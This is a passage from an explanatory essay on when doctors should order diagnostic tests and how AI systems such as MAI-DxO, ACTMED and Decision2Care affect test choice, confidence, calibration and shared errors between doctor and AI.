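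### How AI advice enters the calculation

An AI that estimates a probability from a patient's records can supply *p* directly. The doctor then checks whether that number falls below, inside or above the testing range. This works only if the AI's probabilities are accurate and take into account everything important the doctor knows.

An AI that reports only "suspicious" or "clear" is better treated as a test with its own error rates. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the chance of being ill divided by the chance of being healthy. A flag multiplies the odds by *Se* / (1 − *Sp*), and a clear result multiplies them by (1 − *Se*) / *Sp*. For an AI as accurate as reader B, these factors are 9 and 1/9, so a patient with a 10% chance of disease (odds of 1 to 9) moves to 50% after a flag and to 1.2% after a clear result. Both probabilities are outside the range where one more test of the same quality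 is worth ordering, so the doctor can act on the AI's answer straight away.

Multiplying the odds is valid only if the AI adds new evidence. If the AI has read only the doctor's notes, and she multiplies her odds by 9 because it agrees with her, she counts the same symptoms twice.

Consulting an AI costs very little once a hospital has it, so the row for a free test roughly applies. If a patient has a 0.5% chance of disease, no answer from this AI would justify treating her, although a flag might justify a more accurate test.

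Advice can also change a doctor's estimate of the chance of disease without changing what she should do. Suppose she estimates a patient's chance at 10%, and an AI that gives accurate probabilities estimates it at 15%. She should order the test in either case. If the test is positive, the chance rises to 50% by her estimate or 61% by the AI's, and she should treat the patient either way. If it is negative, the chance falls to 1.2% or 1.9%, and she should not treat.

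Now suppose the AI estimates the patient's chance of disease at 1%. That is below the testing range, so the doctor should send the patient home without a test. If the AI is right, this saves about 0.11 units. But if the patient's chance of disease was actually 10%, skipping the test is 0.71 units worse than ordering it. Assuming that every patient the AI puts at 1% is really at either 1% or 10%, the doctor should follow the advice only if at least 87% of them are at 1%. How far she can trust the AI's estimate depends on its calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

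A flag can also make a test worth ordering when it otherwise would not be. At 1% prevalence, testing everyone costs 209 units per thousand people and doing nothing costs 100, so the doctor should not test. But if reader B has flagged a patient, her chance of disease is 8%. A second, independent test then costs 0.28 units on average, compared with 0.83 for doing nothing and 0.92 for treating her without further testing.

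### Testing for heart attacks

Doctors rarely write down a probability before they order a test, so it is hard to tell whether they test the right patients. In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2019), Mullainathan and Obermeyer studied this for heart attacks, using all 246,265 emergency visits to a large American hospital from 2010 to 2015.

In an emergency department, an electrocardiogram (ECG) and a blood test can raise or lower the suspicion of a blocked heart artery, but neither can confirm one. The definitive test is catheterization, in which a cardiologist threads an instrument into the arteries, injects dye and takes X-rays. It costs tens of thousands of dollars and can cause kidney failure, arterial damage or a stroke. If the cardiologist finds a blockage, they can open it during the same procedure with a metal tube called a stent. Some patients first have a stress test, which makes the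 heart work harder while doctors monitor it. Stress tests cost thousands of dollars and let patients avoid catheterization if they are negative, but delay it if they are positive.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer's rule for when to test is equivalent to the lower end of the testing range. It has no upper end, because a cardiologist has to find a blockage before placing a stent. They give two reasons why a doctor might depart from the rule. She may gain from testing, for instance because the hospital earns a fee, which leads her to test patients below the threshold. Or she may misjudge the probability, which can lead her to test low-risk patients or leave high-risk ones untested. A doctor who judged every probability correctly but was influenced by the fee would test too many patients, but she would never leave a high-risk patient untested. Finding both errors at the same hospital is therefore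 evidence of misjudgement.

To look for them, the researchers trained an algorithm on two-thirds of the data to predict a test's result from what the hospital's records contained when the doctor made her decision. They used the remaining third to find groups of patients where the doctor's choice and the predicted risk disagreed. They then checked what happened to the patients in each group afterwards, rather than assuming the algorithm was right.

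**Over-testing** was the easier mistake to establish, because tested patients have results. The average test cost $89,714 per life-year saved, which many American health economists would accept. But 62% of tests cost more than $150,000 per life-year, and the algorithm could identify these patients in advance. The average hid them because tests on high-risk patients were such good value. (At the £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY that NICE uses, even the average test would look too expensive, though an English hospital would probably pay less for it.)

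Under-testing is harder to prove. An untested patient has no test result, so nobody knows whether a test would have found a blockage. The algorithm can't fill this gap, because it learned only from patients whom doctors chose to test. Doctors may have had good reasons, not recorded in the data, for leaving the others untested, such as how they looked or what they said. ECGs show how much such missing information can matter. The main algorithm did not use them, since the researchers had recordings for only some patients. When they added those recordings, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of these patients, and for all the untested patients with the highest predicted risk. Taking the original predictions at face value would therefore have overstated how many patients the doctors had wrongly left untested.

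So the researchers looked at the patients' health instead. Within 30 days, high-risk untested patients had serious heart problems at rates well above the threshold at which clinical guidelines recommend testing, and a third of these events led to death. Many of these patients never had even an ECG, a cheap and harmless test that doctors give on the slightest suspicion. This fits poorly with the explanation that doctors had recognised the danger but thought the patients too frail for a stent.

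The most convincing evidence compares patients who arrived during different shifts, so it doesn't require the algorithm to be right about each untested patient. Some hospital staff order more heart tests than others, and which staff a patient meets depends largely on when she arrives. Among patients with high predicted risk, those who arrived during the shifts with the most testing were 2.5 percentage points less likely to die in the following year, a reduction of 32%. Across all patients, the extra testing made no statistically significant difference. Staff who test more may also be more careful in other ways, which would exaggerate the benefit of the tests. But if so, one might expect low-risk patients to do better on those shifts too.

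The extent of under-testing is much less certain than its existence. Mullainathan and Obermeyer estimate that the number of under-tested patients is between 15.6% and 99.5% of the number doctors currently test, depending on the policy simulated. Their main data also come from a single top-ranked hospital and are more than a decade old, although the researchers repeated much of the analysis with national Medicare claims.

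"Diagnosing Physician Error" suggests that doctors use too simple a model of risk and pay too much attention to vivid or typical symptoms. Patients with chest pain, for example, get too many tests. If that is right, paying doctors to order fewer tests is a poor remedy, because doctors on the shifts with the least testing also tested fewer of the patients who needed it. An AI that moved tests from low-risk to high-risk patients could reduce both unnecessary and missed tests without raising the total. Whether it would do so depends on how well it can estimate risk for patients whom doctors never tested.

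### Choosing tests one after another

A difficult diagnosis often takes several tests, and each result changes which test should come next. In principle, a computer could work backwards from every possible sequence of tests and results to find the cheapest plan. But even ten tests can be done in more than three million orders, so practical systems usually take shortcuts.

One shortcut is to look only one test ahead. *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a system called ACTMED that does this with a language model. The model estimates the patient's chance of disease, generates a range of plausible results for each available test, and re-estimates the chance given each result. ACTMED then recommends the test that is expected to change the estimate most for its price. A clinician reviews the recommendation, does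 the test and enters the real result, and the process repeats.

ACTMED measures the change from an old probability *p* to a new one *q* as

*q* × log(*q* / *p*) + (1 − *q*) × log((1 − *q*) / (1 − *p*))

and averages this over the imagined results. The average is the expected information gain. It is zero if no result would alter the estimate, and grows as the results become more surprising.

A test can, however, provide a lot of information without benefiting the patient. In the running example, the test yields about 1.7 times as much information about a patient with an 80% chance of disease as about one with a 10% chance. The doctor should still treat the first patient at once, even if she could order a second test, but testing the 10% patient saves 0.61 units compared with treating him. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues recognise that a test matters most when it moves the probability across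 a treatment threshold, but their measure also gives high scores to large changes that cross no threshold.

Two other choices in ACTMED would matter in a hospital. It divides the information gain by the logarithm of the test's cost, so a $10,000 scan counts as only four times as expensive as a $10 blood test. It also stops when no remaining test is likely to move the estimate far enough towards 50%, but 50% is the right dividing line only if a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad. A hospital could fix both by using actual costs and its own treatment threshold, which would bring the method close to the testing range.

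### Microsoft's MAI-DxO

MAI-DxO chooses tests by having a single language model play five doctors who discuss the case. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, another picks up to three tests per round that would best distinguish between them, and a third argues against the leading diagnosis. A fourth looks for cheaper tests that would give the same information, and the fifth checks for mistakes. After each discussion, the panel asks the patient questions, orders tests or, once it is confident enough, gives a diagnosis.

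Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) introduced the system in a preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, and tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The AI began with two or three sentences about each patient. A second language model, the gatekeeper, held the full case and revealed a finding only when the AI asked for it or ordered the right test. Another model judged whether the final diagnosis was close enough to the published one that treatment would be largely the same. The researchers counted each doctor's visit as $300 and took test prices from a large American health system's 2023 price list.

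| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| OpenAI's o3 model alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Without a budget, MAI-DxO cut the cost of o3's work-ups by 40%. o3's accuracy was also 3.3 percentage points higher, but that difference was not statistically significant, so the evidence that MAI-DxO saves money with o3 is much stronger than the evidence that it improves diagnosis. Weaker models had statistically significant gains in accuracy.

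One case shows where the savings came from. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. On its own, o3 suspected an antibiotic was poisoning him, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis for $3,431. MAI-DxO asked whether he had swallowed any sanitizer, confirmed it with a blood test, and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

In the table, moving from the budgeted version to the combined panels costs $4,788 more per case and gets 5.6 more cases right in every hundred, or about $85,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. That is more than the £4,300 to £43,000 that a missed dangerous disease costs if one counts only deaths and values them as in the previous section. At those prices a hospital should choose the budgeted version. The extra tests could still be worth it if patients with diseases this rare and serious lose more from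 a wrong diagnosis, which they might.

Language models without this kind of guidance seem to order many tests. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) reports that, across 200 cases, the models' recommended tests and referrals cost 3.2 times as much as those of physicians. In Nori and colleagues' experiment, o3 alone spent 2.6 times as much as the physicians, but it was also right about four times as often, and each additional correct diagnosis cost only about $8,000. Higher spending on tests is worthwhile if it prevents enough missed cases. Some of the models in the experiment that spent less did so because they never considered the right disease and therefore never ordered the test that would have found it.

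The physicians worked under harsh conditions. All 21 were generalists, and they were not allowed to look anything up because the published answers were online. They attempted only the 56 newest cases, while the AI figures in the table cover all 304.

The follow-up study, published in *Science* in October 2026, made the comparison fairer. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the difficult cases correctly, against 36% for physicians who could use textbooks and online references and 22% for those who could not. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and physicians 47%. A version designed to save money diagnosed 81% of the difficult cases correctly, at less than half the estimated cost of the systems Microsoft compared it with. Lapid (2026) reports in *Microsoft develops AI tool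 that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* that MAI-DxO's work-ups also cost less than the physicians'.

IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, attributes much of the improvement to newer language models and says the staged discussion added to it. 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), another Chinese article, describes a case from the study that suggests what the discussion can add. A patient had been falling, bruising easily and losing teeth. GPT-5 alone concentrated on nerve disease, ordered a series of tests and never found the cause. MAI-DxO connected the patient's bleeding gums with an earlier stomach bypass and a diet with almost no fruit, measured the patient's vitamin C and diagnosed scurvy.

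The physicians in the *Science* study worked alone, but in practice a generalist would refer many of the difficult cases to a specialist. MIRA, a different AI that orders tests, from Heidelberg University Hospital, had a smaller advantage over a panel of six physicians from several specialties. It correctly diagnosed 87.8% of more than 500 emergency cases, against 78.1% for the panel, according to 冯 (2026) in *堪比内科医生，科学家开发医疗AI模型管理患者*. The two studies used different cases, so we can't tell how much of the narrower gap is due to the specialists.

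### What simulated patients and list prices leave out

The biggest omission from the difficult cases is healthy people. Every patient had a disease worth publishing, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false alarms. A system that worked up every tired or dizzy patient as if she had a rare disease would be penalized in this test only for the price of the extra scans. In an ordinary clinic, most such patients would fall below the testing range, and the system would send some of them on to biopsies and drugs they didn't need. The emergency cases are closer to daily practice, but *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes them as closer in form to discharge summaries. Those are more orderly than the account a newly arrived patient can give, because doctors write them once they know how the hospital stay turned out.

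The gatekeeper is also more helpful than most patients. It answers every clear question accurately, and a series of questions counts as a single $300 visit, so asking is nearly free. The man who drank sanitizer admitted it as soon as MAI-DxO asked him. A real patient might deny it or be too confused to answer.

When the AI orders a test that the original doctors never did, the gatekeeper, a language model with access to the final diagnosis, makes up a result that fits the rest of the case. This avoids the problem that Mullainathan and Obermeyer faced, since no patient is ever without a result, but the made-up result could reveal the diagnosis. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's answers found only eight that looked problematic, and none that gave the diagnosis away, so obvious leaks are probably rare. Results chosen to fit the case may also contain fewer of the stray abnormalities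 that real tests turn up, which lead doctors to pursue diseases the patient doesn't have.

List prices leave out most of what a test does to the patient, including radiation, pain, the risk of a stroke during catheterization, and days of waiting while the disease gets worse. Suppose a test's list price corresponds to 0.1 unit, and adding these harms brings the total to 0.3. Testing is then worthwhile when the chance of disease is between 4.4% and 32%, rather than between 2.2% and 42%. An AI that goes by the list price would test a patient with a 3% chance of disease who would be better off going home, and another with a 40% chance who should start treatment immediately. Nori and colleagues call their prices first-order approximations and argue that they are fair for comparing systems because the same prices apply to all of them. That holds if the systems order similar kinds of test, but if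 one orders cheap, risky procedures and another orders expensive, harmless scans, list prices will wrongly favour the first.

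## How far confidence can guide testing

Few doctors work out a testing range. Most order tests until they feel sure enough to act. This works if a doctor's confidence, meaning how likely she thinks she is to be right, rises and falls with her actual chance of being right. If she feels sure too early, she skips the test that would have corrected her. An AI can also make her feel sure too early. If the general practitioner's software had put "bronchitis, 95%" at the top of its list, she would have had even less reason to order the X-ray that could reveal her patient's lung cancer.

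### Calibration and discrimination

If a doctor's confidence is calibrated, 80% of the diagnoses she makes with 80% confidence are correct. Discrimination is the ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones, which shows as higher confidence in the right ones. A doctor can have either without the other. Suppose three doctors each make 100 diagnoses and get 70 right:

| Doctor | Stated confidence | Average confidence | AUROC |
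|---|---|---|---|
| Khan | 70% in every case | 70% | 0.50 |
| Lopez | 99% in the 70 right cases, 95% in the 30 wrong ones | 98% | 1.00 |
| Marsh | 90% in 60 cases (54 right), 40% in the other 40 (16 right) | 70% | 0.79 |

The last column measures discrimination as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right diagnosis has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Confidence assigned at random would score 0.5 on average.

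Khan is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence doesn't show which 30 patients need another test. Lopez is far too confident, but anyone who knew her record could find all 30 mistakes by rechecking the cases where she was only 95% sure. Marsh is calibrated and also discriminates fairly well.

Poor calibration is the easier fault to fix. A hospital that has Lopez's record can learn to treat her "95%" as a warning, but no relabelling of Khan's 70% will separate her right answers from her wrong ones. Until someone makes that correction, Lopez will trust her own numbers and stop testing in all 100 cases.

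### What unjustified certainty costs

For a yes-or-no question, being 95% sure that a patient is healthy means putting her chance of disease at 5%. In the running example, testing is worthwhile once that chance reaches 2.2%, so a doctor should be about 98% sure that a patient is healthy before sending her home untested. At 95%, testing would still halve the expected cost, from 0.5 units to about 0.25, even though the doctor may well feel sure enough to stop.

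Now suppose that the history and examination divide the 1,000 patients into three groups:

| Chance of disease | Patients | Ill | Cheapest action | Cost in units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 5 | Send home | 50 |
| 10% | 400 | 40 | Test | 116 |
| 55% | 100 | 55 | Treat without testing | 45 |

A doctor with calibrated confidence takes the lowest-cost action for each group, at a total cost of 211 units, compared with 290 for testing everyone. If she is too sure that the middle group is healthy and puts their chance of disease at 1%, she sends all 400 home. This saves 40 units on tests but raises missed cases in that group from 4 to 40, and the total cost rises to 495 units. If she is too sure that they are ill and puts their chance at 50%, she treats them all. She misses no cases in that group, but 360 healthy people get unnecessary treatment, and the total cost is 455 units. An AI that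 reported 1% or 50% for the middle group would raise the total cost by the same amounts if doctors believed it.

### Doctors' confidence and the tests they order

In a 2013 experiment, 118 American general internists diagnosed two easier and two harder written cases. They received each case in stages, from the history to the definitive test results, and rated their confidence from 0 to 10 as they went. They got 55.3% of the easier cases right and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4. The more confident they were, the fewer additional tests they requested. They did ask for more reference materials on the harder cases, so they had some sense of the difficulty.

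A confidence rating of 6.4 out of 10 doesn't necessarily mean "64% sure", so the experiment can't show exactly how overconfident the internists were. The small drop in their confidence is more informative, because their chance of being right fell by almost 50 percentage points.

Clinicians' confidence often seems not to match their accuracy. Aiyer, Higham and Yeung, in *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, reviewed 77 studies, of which 33 compared the two. Some found overconfidence and others underconfidence, and there was little sign that experience reliably corrects either. One reason for the mismatch is that confidence can rise when accuracy does not. In one study, clinicians became more confident when they received extra patient information that had no diagnostic value. An uninformative test could therefore do harm as well as waste money, by making a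 doctor more confident in a wrong diagnosis.

The review by Aiyer and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether confidence guides testing. Hospital doctors in the United States ordered more tests when they were less confident. Better-calibrated pathologists were more likely to request further tests when unsure. The review did not grade the quality of the studies, and more than half of them used written cases, where ordering a test costs nothing and no patient is waiting. Explicitly asking doctors to consider alternative diagnoses improved both accuracy and calibration, but simply telling them to reflect did not.

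Doctors can also err by starting from the wrong probability. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (2021), Morgan, Pineles and colleagues asked 553 primary care practitioners, about half of them doctors in training, to estimate the chance of disease in four typical patients. The table gives their median answers and, in brackets, the range supported by research.

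| Suspected disease | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Breast cancer | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (under 0.05%) |
| Poor blood supply to the heart | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.4–2.5%) |
| Urinary tract infection | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.1%) |

The bracketed figures come from an expert panel's reading of the literature. They are debatable for the pneumonia patient, who had a fever, a cough and faint breath sounds. But the gap for breast cancer is about twentyfold, too large for a difference of opinion to explain.

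For pneumonia, 72.5% of the practitioners would have prescribed antibiotics even after a clear chest X-ray. If they meant that, the X-ray was a waste of money, since neither result would have changed the treatment. The practitioners interpreted the clear X-ray about right: their answers imply that it cut the odds of pneumonia to about a third, which agrees with the research. Their mistake was to put the probability of pneumonia at 80% before the X-ray. With exercise stress tests for heart disease, they also misread the result. Their answers imply that a positive test multiplies the odds by 21, when the true figure is between 2 and 3. An AI that supplied an accurate starting probability would fix most of the error for pneumonia but much less of the error for heart disease.

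### What AI advice does to a doctor's confidence

AI advice often makes doctors more confident, whether or not it makes them more accurate. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, gave 21 clinicians and trainees four children's records each. For two of the four, software highlighted behaviours that match the diagnostic criteria for autism and suggested a decision. Average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 2, was 1.33 with the software and 1.09 without it, while accuracy was 57% with it and 67% without. Neither difference was statistically significant, although the paper's discussion describes the rise in confidence (p = .058) as if it were. Most of the rise came from participants who had not finished their medical training.

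Confidence was also no lower when the software's suggestion was wrong (1.40) than when it was right (1.31). That would be worrying if more data confirmed it, but only ten of the decisions involved a wrong suggestion. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) found a similar pattern among 16 clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics, whose confidence rose significantly with AI support while their accuracy did not.

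A larger experiment separated the two effects more clearly. *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) analysed how 22 endoscopists judged 96 videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can turn into cancer. Those who watched first without AI and then with it became more confident and more accurate. Those who watched first with AI and then without it became less confident but no less accurate. They may have stayed accurate because they remembered the videos, but then their confidence should not have fallen either.

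Roser and colleagues also looked at cases where an endoscopist reached a different answer with the AI. When the change was from wrong to right, average confidence rose from 3.4 to 4.2 on a scale from 0 to 9. When it was from right to wrong, confidence rose from 2.8 to 3.8. The second rise is based on only 31 changes and was not statistically significant, but there is no sign that the endoscopists felt less sure after changing to a wrong answer.

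The most informative trial is reported in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Physicians were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet plus RaDaR, a language model trained on rare diseases. The 76 who finished diagnosed five cases each. Those with RaDaR got 49% right, compared with 28% for the others, but their "calibration error" was higher, at 0.48 compared with 0.39.

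To calculate it, the researchers converted each physician's confidence rating to a number from 0 to 1, scored each diagnosis 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and averaged the gap between the two. This is a poor measure of calibration. Lower scores are supposed to be better, but Dr Khan, who is perfectly calibrated, would score 0.42, while Dr Lopez, who is very overconfident, would score 0.29. A physician who, like Khan, gets a share *p* of cases right and always states *p* as her confidence has an error of 2*p*(1 − *p*). That is 0.40 at 28% accuracy and 0.50 at 49%, very close to what the trial found. The higher figure could therefore come entirely from the physicians' higher accuracy.

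A different result from the same trial is harder to explain away. Among wrong diagnoses, physicians with RaDaR rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 65.9% of cases, against 27.1% for those without it. Combining these shares with the accuracy of each group gives:

| Per 100 cases | Internet only | Internet and RaDaR |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 28.0 | 49.4 |
| Wrong, but not confident | 52.5 | 17.2 |
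| Wrong and confident | 19.5 | 33.3 |

RaDaR cut the number of errors by nearly a third but raised the number of confident errors by about 70%. Which matters more depends on how often later tests correct the errors. A physician who is unsure may order another test or refer the patient to a specialist, while one who is confident may do neither. If later tests never correct a confident error, physicians with RaDaR still end up with fewer errors unless those tests correct more than about 60% of the unsure ones. For rare diseases, which often go undiagnosed for years, later tests probably correct a smaller share than that, so RaDaR most likely helped. In an ordinary clinic, where a second test usually settles the diagnosis, the same pattern could leave patients worse off. Chen and colleagues did not follow real patients, so the trial can't show which would happen.

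AI support can also make confidence a better guide to which judgements are right. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), 11 radiologists and an AI model each judged scans with and without support from the other. High-confidence judgements were right 16 percentage points more often than low-confidence ones without support, and 33 points more often with it.

Doctors who know their own limits may also benefit more from the advice. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) analysed 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without AI. Among radiologists of equal accuracy, those whose average confidence was closer to their accuracy tended to improve more. This is only a correlation, and because the measure uses averages, Dr Khan would score perfectly on it even though she can't identify any of her mistakes.

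### Showing doctors the AI's confidence

A doctor who can see how confident the AI is could in principle rely on it when it is probably right and order a test when it isn't. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan tried this with 28 radiologists, oncologists and other professionals, who judged breast ultrasound images with help from an AI that was about 81% accurate. In some rounds the AI gave only its diagnosis, and in later ones it also showed a probability. The researchers counted 90% or more as high confidence.

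Low displayed confidence made participants more careful. They trusted the AI slightly less, agreed with it less often and took longer over the image. A designer would want this effect, but images on which an AI has low confidence are probably harder for people too, which could also explain the extra time.

The evidence on high confidence is much weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract states that high scores "substantially increased trust" and led to over-reliance that reduced accuracy. In the results, trust rose by only 0.1 points on a five-point scale, which was not statistically significant. Accuracy reportedly fell by 1.5 percentage points with high confidence (p = .020) and by 8.7 points with low confidence (p = .675). These figures are hard to believe together because they would make the high-confidence estimate about thirty times as precise as the low-confidence one,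 while the two are about equally precise for trust, agreement and time. The discrepancy would disappear if either the two effects or the two p-values had been swapped. High confidence would have reduced accuracy by 8.7 points in the first case and made no detectable difference in the second, so the experiment can't settle whether high confidence reduces accuracy.

Another option is to hide advice that is likely to be wrong. *Just how sure are you?* (2026), which studies AI models that answer questions about medical images, suggests showing the clinician a recommendation only when the model's confidence passes a threshold, such as 6 on a scale from 1 to 10. This spares her from checking many poor suggestions, but she has to know that a missing recommendation means the model is unsure. If she takes it to mean that nothing is wrong, she will stop testing the patients who most need another look.

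### Asking an AI whether it is right

The simplest way to get a confidence figure from a language model is to ask it to state one in words, as in *Just how sure are you?* Another is to run the model several times on the same case and see how often it gives the same answer. Because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, one can also ask it a yes-or-no question and read off the probability it gives to "yes".

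In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a version of the third method. Their system, Decision2Care, works through a patient's record by answering multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, assigning a probability to every option. It chooses which tests to look up and then picks a diagnosis. The researchers then gave the model the proposed diagnosis and everything it had retrieved, and asked whether this was the patient's main diagnosis. They used the probability of "yes" as the model's confidence.

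They tested this on the records of 546 emergency patients with 12 different diseases. The system diagnosed 475 correctly. They then kept the diagnoses with a confidence of at least 0.70, about half of the total, and marked the rest for a clinician to review:

| Confidence | Cases | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.70 | 269 | 265 | 4 | 98.5% |
| Below 0.70 | 277 | 210 | 67 | 75.8% |

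The model's confidence discriminates well (AUROC 0.831), about as well as agreement between five runs of a rival system, MIRA-v2. It was also far cheaper, at $1.31 for all 546 cases against $103 to $399 for the five runs. Part of this success is due to the mix of patients. Nearly half of the kept cases were appendicitis, which the model almost never got wrong. Among patients without appendicitis, it kept only 35%, with 97.1% accuracy.

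Bao and colleagues also checked whether the system's confidence fell when the evidence got worse. When they withheld the patient's history, overall accuracy dropped to 59%, but the system kept fewer cases and got 97.5% of those right. When they replaced the decisive test results with normal ones, accuracy dropped to 22%, and the system kept only 4% of cases and got about one in six of those wrong. Confidence was therefore a good warning of missing information but a less complete one of misleading information.

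The four confident errors in the main test show how an AI can become sure too soon. In each, confidence jumped from below 0.5 to above 0.7 after a single imaging report. One patient had pancreatitis caused by gallstones. The ultrasound report described the findings as "compatible with acute cholecystitis", an inflamed gallbladder, and the system adopted that diagnosis without ever ordering the cheap blood test for pancreatic enzymes. When the researchers added the enzyme result afterwards, the system kept its wrong diagnosis, but its confidence fell to 0.62, low enough to send the case to a clinician.

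Other systems' confidence may be a much worse guide to their accuracy. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) found that, in a primary care clinic, the AI's confidence rose as it talked with patients, but higher confidence did not go with better accuracy. A hospital therefore has to test each system separately.

The hospital also has to test calibration, which Bao and colleagues acknowledge they have not done. An AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence figures, so halving every figure would leave it unchanged. A confidence of 0.70 from Decision2Care is therefore useful for choosing which cases to review, but it doesn't mean a 70% chance of being right, and a doctor can't compare it with a testing range. To check calibration, the hospital would group its own patients by the AI's confidence and count how many diagnoses in each group were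 right. It would have to follow up patients who had no further tests because the AI's confidence was high, since the count would otherwise miss the most dangerous errors.

Estimating the error rate of confident diagnoses precisely also takes a lot of patients. Decision2Care made 4 errors in 269 such cases, so its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 3.8%. If each error were a missed case at the running example's prices, another test would be worth ordering only if the error rate were above 2.2%, which falls within that range.

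## Counting the errors that doctor and AI make together

A doctor may take the AI's agreement with her as a reason to stop testing. That is sensible if the two tend to be wrong about different patients, because most mistakes will then show up as disagreements. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the diagnosis is right if they tend to be wrong about the same patients. Their separate accuracy figures don't measure how often their errors overlap.

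### The four-cell count

To find out, a hospital has to compare the doctor's and the AI's separate judgements case by case. Each case then falls into one of four cells: both right, only the doctor wrong, only the AI wrong, or both wrong, which is a shared error. Suppose that among the 1,000 patients, the doctor misses 20 of the 100 who are ill, the AI misses 15, and each raises 90 false alarms. Very different counts fit those totals:

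| Patients | Both right | Only doctor wrong | Only AI wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, independent errors | 68 | 17 | 12 | 3 |
| Ill, overlapping errors | 75 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Healthy, independent errors | 729 | 81 | 81 | 9 |
| Healthy, overlapping errors | 770 | 40 | 40 | 50 |

If the errors are independent, the AI is as likely to miss a patient the doctor misses as one she detects. It therefore misses 15% of the 20 patients she misses, or 3. In the overlapping version, it misses half of those 20, or 10.

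Now suppose the hospital treats anyone whom the doctor or the AI flags. If their errors are independent, the hospital misses 3 cases and has 171 false alarms, which costs 201 units. If their errors overlap, it misses 10 cases and has 130 false alarms, which costs 230. The doctor alone costs 290 and the AI alone 240. None of the costs in this section include clinicians' time. With overlapping errors, adding the doctor to the AI saves only 10 units, and her time could easily cost that much.

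A second reader can correct a mistake only by being right where the first is wrong. If the doctor's 20 misses included all 15 of the AI's, she could not catch any of the patients the AI missed. Shared false alarms, however, reduce the number of needless treatments, because two alarms about the same healthy patient lead to only one treatment.

The result also depends on the cost ratio. With overlapping errors, adding the doctor to the AI prevents 5 missed cases and causes 40 more false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a missed case is more than 8 times as bad as a false alarm. If false alarms are the bigger worry, the hospital can treat only patients flagged by both the doctor and the AI. With independent errors, this rule leads to 32 missed cases and 9 false alarms, which cost 329 units at the usual prices. The rule is better than the AI alone only if a missed case is less than about 5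 times as bad as a false alarm.

### How often errors coincide

Engineers faced the same question when they tried to make software safer by having separate teams each write their own version of a program. The flap controls of the Airbus A310 ran two such versions and disconnected the system if their outputs differed. This protects against a mistake in one version, but not if both make the same mistake, because their outputs then match.

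In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that used radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. In 1984, the researchers ran each program on a million test cases, and 23 of the programs were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

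The shared failures involved programs from both universities, so common teaching is unlikely to explain them. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer overlooked the same special case in geometry. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They caution that their result comes from one small application. A second program can still help, since joint failures were rare.

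A doctor and an AI probably differ more than two programming students do, but some patients are hard for both. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians with five language models, including GPT-4, on 2,133 written cases. Physicians left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 49% of cases, and the best model in 34%. If these errors were independent, both would miss the diagnosis in 17% of cases, but the published figures imply about 24%, 1.4 times as many. When the best model failed, a physician still had the right diagnosis about 30% of the time. If errors in the running example overlapped by the same factor, there would be about 4 shared misses, and letting either the doctor or the AI raise the alarm would cost about 209 units. By this standard, the version with 10 shared misses is pessimistic.

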